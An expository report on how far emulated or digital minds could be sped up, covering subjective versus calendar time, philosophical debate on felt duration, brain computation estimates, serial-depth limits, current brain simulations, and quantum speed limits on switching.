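# Physical limits on computation and how far subjective time could be sped up

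## What it means to speed up subjective time

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation. The usual example is an emulated human brain, a program that reproduces the activity of a person's neurons closely enough to think and remember as that person did. Nobody has built one. Chemistry limits how fast a biological neuron can fire, but if such programs are possible, engineers could speed them up by running them on faster computers. The same train of thought would then take less time as measured by an ordinary clock.

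Calendar time is what ordinary clocks outside the mind measure. Subjective time is the amount of experience or thought that the mind goes through, counted in the years an ordinary human would need for it. The speed-up factor, K, is subjective time divided by calendar time. A human has K = 1, a program on a machine half as fast as a brain has K = 0.5, and a paused program has K = 0.

| K | Subjective time in one calendar day | Subjective time in one calendar year | Calendar time for an 80-year life |
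|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 1,000 years | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 1 million years | 42 minutes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.7 million years | 1 billion years | 2.5 seconds |

A fast mind's own thoughts would seem to run at a normal pace, but the outside world would seem slow. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an "upload" (an emulated brain) runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches its surroundings through a video camera. It would see everything slowed down a thousandfold. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so at K = 1,000 the fall would seem to last almost seven minutes. If a human took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like nearly three hours to the upload.

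### Why speed is always relative

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing, Anders Sandberg starts from the remark that "if everything speeded up equally, there would be no change". If every process in the universe doubled its pace overnight, including clocks, orbits, chemical reactions, light and thought, no measurement could reveal the difference, because people would count the faster ticks of a clock twice as fast. We notice time mostly through how things change relative to one another. On Sandberg's account, speeding something up therefore means making more events of one kind happen relative to events of another kind, or making an event come before something it used to follow. For example, a weather forecast that takes years to compute becomes useful if it can be computed in a few hours, because it then arrives before the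 weather does.

K therefore has to be measured against a fixed standard, which is calendar time. In a society where everyone ran at K = 1,000, people would talk, quarrel and build careers at what seemed to them a normal pace, but their harvests and sea voyages would seem to take a thousand times as long. Their cameras would also get less light per frame. A sensor that samples more often collects less energy in each sample, and Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to fast sensors. Under the same lighting, a camera that took a thousand times as many frames per second would gather a thousandth of the light in each.

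### Level, growth and number

People who say that subjective time is "speeding up" may be referring to any of several quantities. One is K, the number of subjective years a mind lives through per calendar year. Another is the growth rate of K. A third is N, the number of minds running at once. Each can be large while the others are small.

The two quantities people most often confuse are the level of compression and its growth. In a 2009 online exchange, one participant claimed that the compression of subjective time could be exponential, and another asked whether this meant the "compression rate" might keep growing exponentially. The first objected that a rate already describes growth, so an exponentially growing rate would be a claim about the derivative of the compression. The questioner had meant the ratio, K, and added that the distinction makes no difference for an exponential, because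 every derivative of an exponential is also exponential.

That last point is correct. If K starts at K₀ and doubles every T years, then after t calendar years

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(t/T), and dK/dt = (ln 2 / T) · K(t),

so K and its derivative grow in step. But the amount of subjective time that a mind has lived through is neither of these. It is the sum of K over the period:

S(t) = K₀ · (T / ln 2) · (2^(t/T) − 1).

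If K₀ = 1 and K doubles every ten years, then after a century K is 1,024 and the mind has lived through about 14,800 subjective years, half of them in the final decade. A mind that ran at a constant K = 1,024 for the same century would have lived through 102,400 subjective years with no growth. The agreement between level and growth also breaks down when growth stops being exponential, and a physical limit would make it stop. Once K reaches a ceiling, its growth rate falls to zero, but the level stays at its maximum and subjective years keep accumulating at that pace. Proof of a ceiling would therefore refute a forecast of endless acceleration but not a forecast of very fast minds.

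Running more minds is different from running one mind faster. Together, N minds at speed K live through N × K subjective years per calendar year, so a thousand minds at human speed and one mind at K = 1,000 yield the same total. But each of the thousand minds lives only one year in that time, which is too short for a project that takes one thinker a century. It is easier to use extra hardware to add minds than to speed them up, because some computations can't be divided among processors. Sandberg's example is the three-body problem, which involves calculating how three bodies move under their mutual gravity. Each stretch of the path depends on the stretch before it, so splitting the path among more processors does not help. A life is similar, because today's thoughts depend on yesterday's.

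### Whether a faster run holds more experience

All of this assumes that running the same computation twice as fast gives twice the experience per calendar hour. On a modest reading, this means only that twice as much happens. If a program needs sixteen calendar hours to go through a waking day at K = 1 and eight at K = 2, then two such days, with all their thoughts and conversations, fit in the time one took before. On a bolder reading, the experience also counts for twice as much, so a calendar hour of toothache at K = 2 would be twice as bad for the sufferer as a calendar hour of equally intense toothache at K = 1.

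The argument from computational equivalence supports both readings. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, passes through a sequence of configurations, each determined by the one before. The model doesn't specify how long the machine spends in each configuration. If a mind is a computation of this sort, then a fast run and a slow run are the same computation, and whatever depends only on the computation must be the same in both, including how good or bad the experience is. A run that takes half the calendar time would therefore contain twice as much experience per hour.

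The philosopher Andreas Mogensen presents and rejects this argument in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He imagines a woman, Simone, with probes in her nervous system that record all her neural activity from birth, down to the molecules. After her death, programmers use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, on hardware with different clock speeds. One run finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen supposes for the sake of argument that the simulations are conscious and that exactly the same experiences occur in each. He rejects the next step, which many people find intuitive, that the life must then be equally good or bad for the person in every run, at least so far as its goodness depends on how it feels.

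He replies that the argument from computation relies on mistaking a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that Turing machines leave out time, and defenders answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. Conscious experience unfolds in time, so a model without time is presumably incomplete, and the absence of duration from the model is no evidence that duration is irrelevant. This reply blocks the inference, but it leaves open whether time has anything to do with how bad a pain is, since a model can be incomplete in ways that don't matter to the question at hand.

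A second argument for equal value is that Simone cannot tell from the inside which run she is in, and that experiences nobody can tell apart from the inside are equally good or bad. Mogensen answers that telling two experiences apart requires some way of pairing the moments of one with the moments of the other. Pairing them by clock time or by subjective time favours that measure from the start. If any one-to-one pairing is allowed instead, a problem arises for a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. The rule f(t) = 2t pairs every instant of the shorter pain with an instant of the longer one, and the mind cannot distinguish the instants in any pair. The argument would therefore count the two pains as equally bad, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

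### What "felt duration" could be

Mogensen's larger complaint is that nobody has a clear idea of what subjective duration is. He sets aside judged duration, a person's belief about how much time has passed, because someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. He instead examines two theories of felt duration, the experience of time as passing at a certain rate.

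The cognitivist theory, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips favour, explains felt duration by the speed of conscious thought relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at sixty miles an hour reported that a few seconds seemed like five minutes; on this theory, his thoughts had sped up while the car had not. Mogensen finds the explanation plausible and sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because thoughts move faster alongside it. The theory also implies that an upload at K = 1,000 would not feel time slow down if its virtual world ran at the same pace as its thoughts, even though it would live through a thousand years per calendar year.

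The quantum theory (unrelated to quantum physics) holds that experience comes in discrete frames, like those of a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter to someone in pain. The best general answer he finds is that each frame is a short burst of pain followed by a gap of unconsciousness, so a higher frame rate packs the bursts more densely. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x, which is a factor of two when gaps are as long as bursts. For a million-fold speed-up to make an hour of pain a million times worse, pain would have to fill only about a millionth of an ordinary painful hour. Even then, the hour would be worse because more clock time was spent in pain, which doesn't support the view that subjective time is what matters.

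That calculation assumes that each burst keeps its length when the mind speeds up. Faster hardware might well shorten the bursts too, and then it matters whether a shorter burst contains less pain. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) imagines two minds that feel pleasure during each tick of a clock. If one mind's ticks last twice as long, that mind seems to get twice as much pleasure from each tick. The only way he could see to avoid this conclusion was to deny that pleasure exists at an instant. Pleasure would then belong to the tick as a whole, and changing the tick's length would not change the pleasure's value. On that view, the bold reading still holds. A reader replying to Mogensen in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper for an online forum, reached a similar conclusion by considering hardware. Lowering a processor's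 clock speed lengthens the wait between bursts of signals without slowing the signals themselves, and that wait seems no more relevant to welfare than dreamless sleep.

The case against the bold reading is thus weaker than the case against any particular theory of felt duration. Mogensen offers no positive argument that clock time is the right measure, and it would have the awkward consequence that the operators of Simone's simulation could multiply the total pleasure in a happy life by lowering the clock speed, without adding any thoughts to it. The working paper *Welfare and felt duration* (Mogensen, 2023) gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that both usually accompany some deeper property of experience that does. The essay *The subject in subjective time* holds that subjective time is what we actually care about and that this intuition is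 very strong where the two measures differ greatly, though it also notes that academic papers rarely draw the distinction. Researchers who have studied the matter disagree widely. Jason Schukraft gave a 70% probability to there being morally relevant differences in the rate of subjective experience across animal species, while Mogensen gives 10 to 30% and calls his own view not very stable.

Another difficulty also affects the modest reading. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee doubts that stretches of experience have any intrinsic felt length, and Mogensen likewise worries that conscious thought has no natural units. Comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem does not arise for an emulated human brain, because K compares a run of a computation with a run of the same computation at human speed. For a mind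 unlike any human one, how meaningful K is depends on the comparison chosen.

The modest reading is enough for the physics of fast computing, because a limit on how quickly a device can switch is a limit on how many steps of a mind fit into a calendar second, whatever those steps are worth to anyone. Arguments about survival don't depend on felt duration either, but they need the further premise that inventions, conflicts and other sources of danger keep pace with thought. The bold reading is needed only to estimate how much happiness or suffering a fast future would contain, and Mogensen's doubts are worth taking seriously there.

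K probably has a ceiling, because each step of a computation takes some time, signals between the parts of a machine travel no faster than light, and ordinary computing gives off heat. That ceiling might be a few factors of ten above human speed, or several dozen. Its height may also affect how long a civilisation lasts. If the risk of extinction builds up with each subjective year, a civilisation at K = 1,000,000 would face a million years' worth of risk in one calendar year. If the risk depends on calendar time instead, the same civilisation would have a million subjective years to think about each calendar year's risk.

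## What has to run faster in a mind, and how fast machines run now

To speed up a mind, an engineer has to know how much computing it does and how much of that has to happen in order. Nobody knows either figure for a human brain, so this report uses a reference mind that performs 10^15 operations (a million billion) per subjective second, holds 10^15 bits in memory, and updates its neurons once every subjective millisecond. An operation here means one simple piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

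### Where the numbers come from

The operation count follows *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey of the evidence for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His main method is to count the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a spike reaches the average synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive per second across the whole brain. At the low end he allows one operation per arrival, enough to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. At the high end he allows 100, to leave room for more complicated behaviour at the synapse. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.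 He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Several older estimates assume a firing rate of around 100 spikes per second, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith prefers the low rate because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would already use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

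A count based on neurons instead of synapses gives a similar answer. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron, the integrate-and-fire model, adds up incoming signals and fires when the sum passes a threshold. It takes about 5 to 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need between 4 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^15 operations per second. The reference mind performs about 12 operations per neuron per millisecond, which is just enough for this model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane, would raise the total to about 10^17 operations per second.

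There are serious reasons to think 10^15 is too low. Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives at a synapse. A program that had to update every synapse every millisecond would perform 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each requiring at least one operation. Some artificial neural networks that closely imitate single neurons use 10^7 to 10^10 operations per second per cell, or roughly 10^18 to 10^21 for a whole brain. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence, since imitating a neuron with that many operations doesn't prove that so many are needed.

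He is also asking about performance at tasks, and leaves out whether the machine would be conscious or would continue the life of a particular person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard for an emulation, which must reproduce the causes inside the brain as well as its outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. Nobody has established which level is necessary, and the report calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", citing a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. For a mind uploaded from a human brain, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) takes 10^18 to 10^25 as the most likely range, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The size of the reference mind is therefore plausible for something that thinks as well as a person, but optimistic for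 a copy of a person.

The memory figure is just as uncertain. Estimates of a synapse's storage range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, so 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold between 2.5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 bits, not counting the wiring. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a program that stored such an address for each of 10^14 synapses would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits for the addresses alone. The reference mind's figure of 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, therefore assumes some compression.

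The millisecond figure comes from neurons, whose spikes last about that long. The fastest human neurons on record fire in bursts at up to 450 spikes per second, or one every 2.2 milliseconds. Some senses rely on even finer timing. But Carlsmith guesses that in many parts of the brain only the average firing rate matters, in which case a program could update those parts less often.

### Throughput and serial depth

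Throughput is the total number of operations per second over all parts of a machine. A machine with a throughput of 10^18 performs a thousand times as many operations per second as the reference mind needs at human speed, but it can run that mind at K = 1,000 only if it can divide the work among its parts.

Much of a brain's work can easily be split among processors. Within any one millisecond, millions of processors could each update a few thousand neurons. But the milliseconds themselves have to be computed in order, because if one neuron's spike makes a second neuron fire, no processor can work out the second spike before it has the first. A subjective second therefore requires at least a thousand sequential updates, however many processors the machine has.

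The steps within each update must also happen in order, since the program has to sum a neuron's inputs before it can compare the sum with the threshold. According to Sandberg, one processor needs a time proportional to N to add N numbers, but N processors can do it in about log N rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. A neuron with 10,000 active inputs needs 14 such rounds. The program then needs a few more steps to decay the old voltage, test the threshold and reset the cell. The serial depth, D, is the number of steps that must follow one another to compute one subjective millisecond. With one update per millisecond, D is a little under 20. It could approach 200 if the program needs ten updates per millisecond, which is common in brain simulation. D = 1 would require special hardware that does an entire update in one step.

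The limit on speed follows directly. If a machine takes f steps per second, one subjective millisecond takes at least D/f seconds of calendar time, and one subjective second takes at least 1,000 × D/f. The speed-up factor is one second divided by that time, so

K ≤ f / (1,000 × D).

Ordinary processors take about three billion steps per second (3 gigahertz, or GHz). The table shows the highest K possible at that rate and the size of machine needed to reach it.

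| D | Highest K at 3 GHz | Operations per second at that K | Processors at which the serial chain takes as long as the shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 3 × 10^20 | 10^11 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^10 |

The last column, which counts a processor as a unit that performs one operation per step, rests on Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel, n processors run it faster than a single processor by a factor of

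1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 99% of a program can run in parallel, 100 processors make it about 50 times as fast and 1,000 make it about 91 times as fast. Adding processors can never make it more than 100 times as fast, because the remaining 1% takes as long as before.

The reference mind is far more parallel than that. It performs 10^12 operations per subjective millisecond, and only D of them form the chain. A single 3 GHz processor would need almost four calendar days for one subjective second (K = 0.000003). With D = 100, the serial share is one part in 10^10, so extra processors can multiply that speed by at most 10^10, which gives K = 30,000 again. Ten billion processors would reach half of that maximum, and another ninety billion would raise the speed by a factor of only 1.8.

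The dispute over the brain's operation count matters less for speed than it first appears to, because the maximum K depends on serial depth. A mind that needs 10^18 operations per second instead of 10^15 needs a thousand times as many processors to reach the same K, but its maximum K stays the same unless the extra detail also lengthens the chain of steps that must run in order. Some kinds of detail do lengthen it. For example, one of the networks in Carlsmith's survey uses seven layers of artificial cells to imitate a single neuron, and each layer can run only after the one before it. Extra chemistry that a program can compute in parallel with everything else doesn't lengthen the chain.

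A better program could shorten the chain too. D depends on the method used to compute a mind, and Sandberg warns that it is harder to estimate how far we are from the limits of algorithms than from the limits of physics. Even when a problem is hard in general, people often find shortcuts for the cases that matter to them. If a program could predict in one pass what a patch of cortex would do over the next ten milliseconds, it would skip nine out of ten updates. Nobody has shown whether this would work for a whole brain.

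Amdahl's law assumes a problem of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually tackle bigger problems, and that it is mostly the parallel part that grows. Sotala applies this to minds, suggesting that extra parallel hardware might not make a mind faster but could give it something like a larger working memory. It could then follow more trains of thought at once or weigh more considerations in a decision. Such a mind might well finish a piece of research sooner, but its K would be the same because each thought would still take as long.

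### What speed costs

The economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society of emulated workers, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range. To run an em ten times as fast, its owner spreads its neurons over ten times as many processors. The hardware costs ten times as much per calendar year, but the em lives ten subjective years in that time, so each subjective year costs the same. Above what Hanson calls the "top cheap speed", cost rises faster than speed, because the owner has to pay for processors that spend much of their time waiting, or for faster and less economical ones, which also use more energy per operation. He puts typical ems at about a thousand times human speed and the fast end at about a million.

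Under Amdahl's law, a mind running at a fraction r of its maximum speed needs 1/(1 − r) times as much processor time per subjective year as it would on a single processor. It needs 11% more at a tenth of the maximum speed, twice as much at half, and a hundred times as much at 99%. A mind with D = 10 on 3 GHz hardware would therefore need little extra processor time up to about K = 30,000.

Hanson's typical speedup of K = 1,000 fits easily within the serial limit, since a 3 GHz clock allows 3,000 serial steps per subjective millisecond. At K = 1,000,000, the same clock allows only three, so that speedup would require either special-purpose circuits or a much faster clock than today's. The thousandfold figure therefore deserves much more confidence than the millionfold one.

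### How fast machines run now

Processor clock rates rose steeply until the mid-2000s and have stayed at a few gigahertz since. For decades, manufacturers could shrink transistors and run them faster without drawing more power per square millimetre of chip, a pattern called Dennard scaling. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) notes that this scaling has increasingly failed since chips passed the 65-nanometre generation, which reached the market in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors and used them to add processor cores to each chip.

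Throughput therefore kept growing. Japan's K computer (the name is unrelated to the speed-up factor K) led the world rankings in 2011 with about 11 petaflops, or 1.1 × 10^16 operations per second. El Capitan, an American machine that took the lead in 2024, exceeds 1.5 × 10^18. In theory, that is enough to run the reference mind at K = 1,500, and twenty machines of that size would reach the limit for D = 100. In 2012 Sotala described the growth in computing power as increasingly parallel, a trend that has continued since, and warned that a future computer might not be able to use its extra power to run a mind faster.

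Actual brain simulations run far more slowly than that. The table gives their speed as K, though none of them is a mind.

| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Patch of cortex | about 10^5 | about 10^9 | 1 graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 0.54 |
| 2019 | Patch of cortex | about 10^5 | about 10^9 | SpiNNaker, a machine built to imitate neurons | 1 |
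| 2022 | Patch of cortex | about 10^5 | about 10^9 | IBM INC-3000, 345 nodes | 4 |
| 2023 | Patch of cortex | about 10^5 | about 10^9 | neuroAIx, 35 circuit boards | 20 |
| 2021 | Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 0.0017 |
| 2023 | Human-scale whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 0.008 to 0.015 |

The first four rows come from Senk and colleagues, who compared machines running the same model of the circuitry under one square millimetre of cortex. When researchers published the model in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. The fastest machine in the table runs twenty times faster than real time. It is a cluster of 35 boards with reconfigurable chips, which engineers can rewire for a particular task.

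Adding processors helped much less than changing the design. On one type of conventional processor, quadrupling the nodes from three to twelve made the simulation only 1.9 times as fast. On a newer type, doubling them from one to two made it 1.3 times as fast. The 35 boards were also five times as fast as the 345-node machine. Programs for this model advance it in steps of at most 0.1 milliseconds, so at K = 20 a machine has at most five microseconds for each step. Conventional processors take longer than that just to exchange messages between nodes. In practice the serial chain includes every message that a processor has to wait for, and a message can take thousands of times as long as an addition.

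The human-scale simulations in the last two rows are the largest for which Zanichelli and colleagues report a measured speed. The whole-brain simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. Its creators set average rates between 7 and 30 spikes per second, far above Carlsmith's estimate, and a network that fired less often would probably run faster. Its graphics processors had about 1.8 × 10^15 bits of memory in total, slightly more than the reference mind needs. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does.

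*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24.4 petaflops, about 1% of those nodes' peak, partly because a spike is a very small message. The average packet held 357 bytes, but the network's links reach full efficiency at several thousand, so packets sent one at a time would use only about 4% of the available capacity. The program therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. Because signals in real brains take a while to reach distant regions, it can also send those messages early and deliver them at the right simulated moment. To save memory, it recreates synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all.

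Within the range the team tested, a simulation of this size speeds up almost in proportion to the number of nodes. Spreading the same network over more nodes achieved 94% of the ideal gain in speed, a much higher share than for the small patch of cortex. A whole brain has so many neurons to update at each step that the processors rarely run out of work.

The human-scale simulations measure how quickly a present-day machine can move signals around a network as large as a brain, and the fastest of them needed more than a minute of real time for each simulated second. These speeds are not a forecast for digital minds, because the models only approximate a brain. Nobody has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse, so the models take their wiring from brain scans and statistical rules. They also use simple neurons. Detailed neurons require much more computing power. A simulation of the mouse cortex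 with only nine million neurons, each modelled in biophysical detail, used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

Message delays would limit K even if the program were perfect. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link between nodes. If each subjective millisecond had to wait for one such crossing, K could not exceed about 930, however many nodes the machine had. If each tenth of a subjective millisecond had to wait for one, the limit would be about 93.

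## How fast a single step can be: quantum speed limits

The formula K ≤ f / (1,000 × D) does not limit f, the number of steps a machine takes per second. Engineers may raise f far above today's few gigahertz, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical change, and that minimum depends on the energy of the part that changes.

Each step of a computation must leave some part of the machine in a state that a measurement could distinguish from the previous one. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning that a system prepared in one has no chance of being found in the other. The 0 and 1 states of a bit, for example, are orthogonal. A quantum speed limit is the shortest time in which a system of given energy can go from one state to an orthogonal one.

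### The two limits

In 1927 Werner Heisenberg proposed that energy and time obey an uncertainty relation like the one for position and momentum. Its meaning was unclear because time is not a property one measures on a particle. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017), Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm settled its meaning in 1945 by interpreting the relation as a statement about how long a system takes to change.

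Their limit depends on the energy spread, ΔE, which is the standard deviation of the results if one measured the energy of many identically prepared systems. Mandelstam and Tamm started from the fact that a small energy spread forces every measurable quantity to change slowly. They applied this to the probability P that the system would still turn up in its original state, and found that P cannot fall faster than

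P(t) = cos²(2π ΔE t / h),

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. This curve first reaches zero at t = h/(4ΔE), so no system can reach an orthogonal state sooner.

The weakness of this limit is that the energy spread can be enormous even when the average energy is modest. A system might almost always have low energy but have a tiny chance of having a very high one. That tiny chance can make ΔE as large as one likes, and the minimum time then shrinks towards zero. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed the gap. They proved that the time is also at least

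t = h / (4E),

where E is the system's average energy above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have. Both limits hold at once, and whichever gives the longer time is the one that matters.

Only some kinds of energy raise the limit on computing speed. Throwing a computer across a room gives it kinetic energy, and an observer in the room would see it pass through a series of distinct positions, but it would compute no faster. Margolus and Levitin therefore measure energy and count states from the viewpoint of someone moving with the machine.

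### Why average energy limits speed

The proof is short. A system with uncertain energy is in a superposition of states that each have a definite energy. Let p_n be the probability of finding energy E_n, with the ground state's energy set to zero. Each of these components behaves like a clock hand that turns E_n/h times per second, so that after time t it has turned through an angle x_n = 2πE_n t/h. At the start all the hands point the same way. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out exactly:

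Σ p_n cos x_n = 0 and Σ p_n sin x_n = 0.

For every x that isn't negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Multiplying this inequality by p_n for each component and adding up the results gives

Σ p_n cos x_n ≥ 1 − (2/π) Σ p_n x_n − (2/π) Σ p_n sin x_n.

When the hands cancel, the left side and the last sum are both zero. The remaining sum, Σ p_n x_n, equals 2πEt/h, because the average of the E_n is E. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/(4E).

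The same inequality identifies the fastest possible state. Its two sides are equal only at x = 0 and x = π, so every hand must either stand still or have made exactly half a turn. The stationary hand is the ground state. The two hands cancel only if they have equal weights, so the moving hand must have energy 2E for the average to be E. Such a system reaches an orthogonal state in time h/(4E) and returns to its original state after the same time again.

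A system that only flips back and forth between two states isn't computing much. Margolus and Levitin also worked out how fast a system can run through a cycle of N mutually orthogonal states. The average time per step is at least

((N − 1)/N) × h/(2E),

which is h/(4E) for two states and approaches h/(2E) for a long cycle. They showed that ordinary large objects could in principle run through long sequences at very nearly this rate.

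As a result, published versions of the theorem differ by a factor of two. In the original theorem, the minimum time for a single change to an orthogonal state is h/(4E). Over a long run of changes, the minimum average time per change is h/(2E). *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, a later paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, draws the same distinction. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, gives h/(2E) as the minimum for any change to an orthogonal state, while Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, uses a maximum rate equivalent to one change per h/(4E). The original paper uses the long-run rate for its well-known figure that one extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

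### From one electronvolt to a ceiling on K

Planck's constant has units of energy multiplied by time, so it gives a minimum time for a step only when divided by an energy. Doubling the energy halves that minimum time. Planck's constant therefore sets a top speed for computing only in combination with a limit on how much energy a working part can hold.

One electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. A part with that much energy above its ground state needs at least

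6.6 × 10^-34 / (4 × 1.6 × 10^-19) ≈ 1.0 × 10^-15 seconds

to switch, so it can switch about 10^15 times per second, or half that in a long sequence. Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, reached the same figure for a hypothetical device that switches by moving single electrons at 1 eV. He noted that a machine's mass also contains energy, but presumably only the portion that takes part in the computation counts.

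The strength of chemical bonds limits how fast machines built of molecules can run. Sandberg cites a 1992 estimate by Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied how molecular machinery might work. Above about 10^15 transitions per second, the energy involved exceeds the energy of the chemical bonds, and the machine starts to break up. The quantum limit shows why this happens near that rate. A part that steps 10^15 times per second needs at least 1 to 2 eV, and breaking a typical carbon-carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV. At several times that rate, each moving part would need as much energy as the bonds that keep it in place.

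With f = 10^15, the formula for the highest speed-up becomes

K ≤ 10^12 / D.

The table applies the single-change limit to several energies, for a mind with a serial depth of 10.

| Energy of the switching part | Shortest possible step | Steps per second | Highest K at D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 eV | 3 × 10^-10 s | 3 × 10^9 (today's clock rate) | 3 × 10^5 |
| 0.026 eV (typical heat energy at room temperature) | 4 × 10^-14 s | 2.5 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
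| 1 eV | 1 × 10^-15 s | 10^15 | 10^11 |
| 3.6 eV (a carbon–carbon bond) | 3 × 10^-16 s | 3.5 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^11 |

For the reference mind, with D between 20 and 200, Drexler's ceiling gives K between about 5 × 10^9 and 5 × 10^10. At the higher figure, the mind would live through nearly 1,600 subjective years in one calendar second.

Today's processors are five to six orders of magnitude below the ceiling, but some single devices are already closer to it. Sandberg notes that semiconductor and optical switches can operate in about a picosecond (10^-12 seconds), which would allow K = 10^9 / D if a whole computer could run as fast as its fastest switch.

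The quantum limit requires very little energy at today's speeds, as the first row of the table shows, and chips use far more. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explained that a conventional computer stores each bit in a great many electrons, which makes it more reliable and easier to manufacture, and that nearly all of its energy is in the mass of its particles. Brains are slower than chips, and a neuron that takes a millisecond to fire would need only about 10^-12 eV to satisfy the theorem. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) describes biological information processing as much slower than the limit, except in photosynthesis, because a leaf absorbs light through a quantum process that can run at full speed.

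The theorem concerns the energy present in a part while it switches. A machine could in principle recover all of this energy and use it for the next step. Separate limits apply to how much of it turns into heat.

### Fast minds or many minds

The quantum limit also caps how many operations per second a computer can perform with a fixed amount of energy. Lloyd considers a computer that divides an energy E among N logic gates, the devices that carry out its elementary operations. Each gate has energy E/N, so it can operate at most 4E/(hN) times per second. Together, the gates can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. This maximum doesn't depend on N, so it is the same whether the energy drives a few fast gates or many slow ones.

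For digital minds, this is a choice between faster minds and more minds. Doubling a mind's speed would require doubling the energy in each of its gates. Running two such minds at the original speed would require twice as many gates, with the original energy in each. Both options double the total energy and the total subjective years lived per calendar year.

Suppose that the gates of a computer together hold one joule, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. At the long-run rate, they could perform 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The reference mind needs 10^15 operations per subjective second, so the number of minds multiplied by their speed-up could be at most 3 × 10^18. The joule could drive thirty million minds at K = 10^11, or 3 × 10^18 minds at human speed. (This is generous, because it treats each addition as one elementary change when it really takes many.)

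The symmetry ends at Drexler's ceiling, where every gate holds as much energy as its bonds can withstand. Extra energy can still run more minds, but putting it into the existing gates would destroy them. In molecular hardware, then, the number of minds could keep growing with the energy supply long after their speed had stopped increasing.

When the energy in the formula is that of a whole machine, the result is the total rate of distinct changes across all its parts, not the time for one step of thought. If a thousand gates each flip once in a picosecond, one slightly after another, the machine passes through a thousand distinct states in that picosecond, but each gate flips only once. Margolus and Levitin therefore interpret their rate as a total across all parts of a system, and compare it to the throughput of a parallel computer. K depends on the serial chain, and therefore on the energy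 in each gate.

Lloyd points out that the best way to divide the energy depends on the task. A compact computer with its energy concentrated in a few places suits serial work, and one with its energy spread evenly over a larger volume suits parallel work. A fast mind needs some of both, because most of its work is parallel but its chain of serial steps limits its speed.

### Whether a computer could reach the limit

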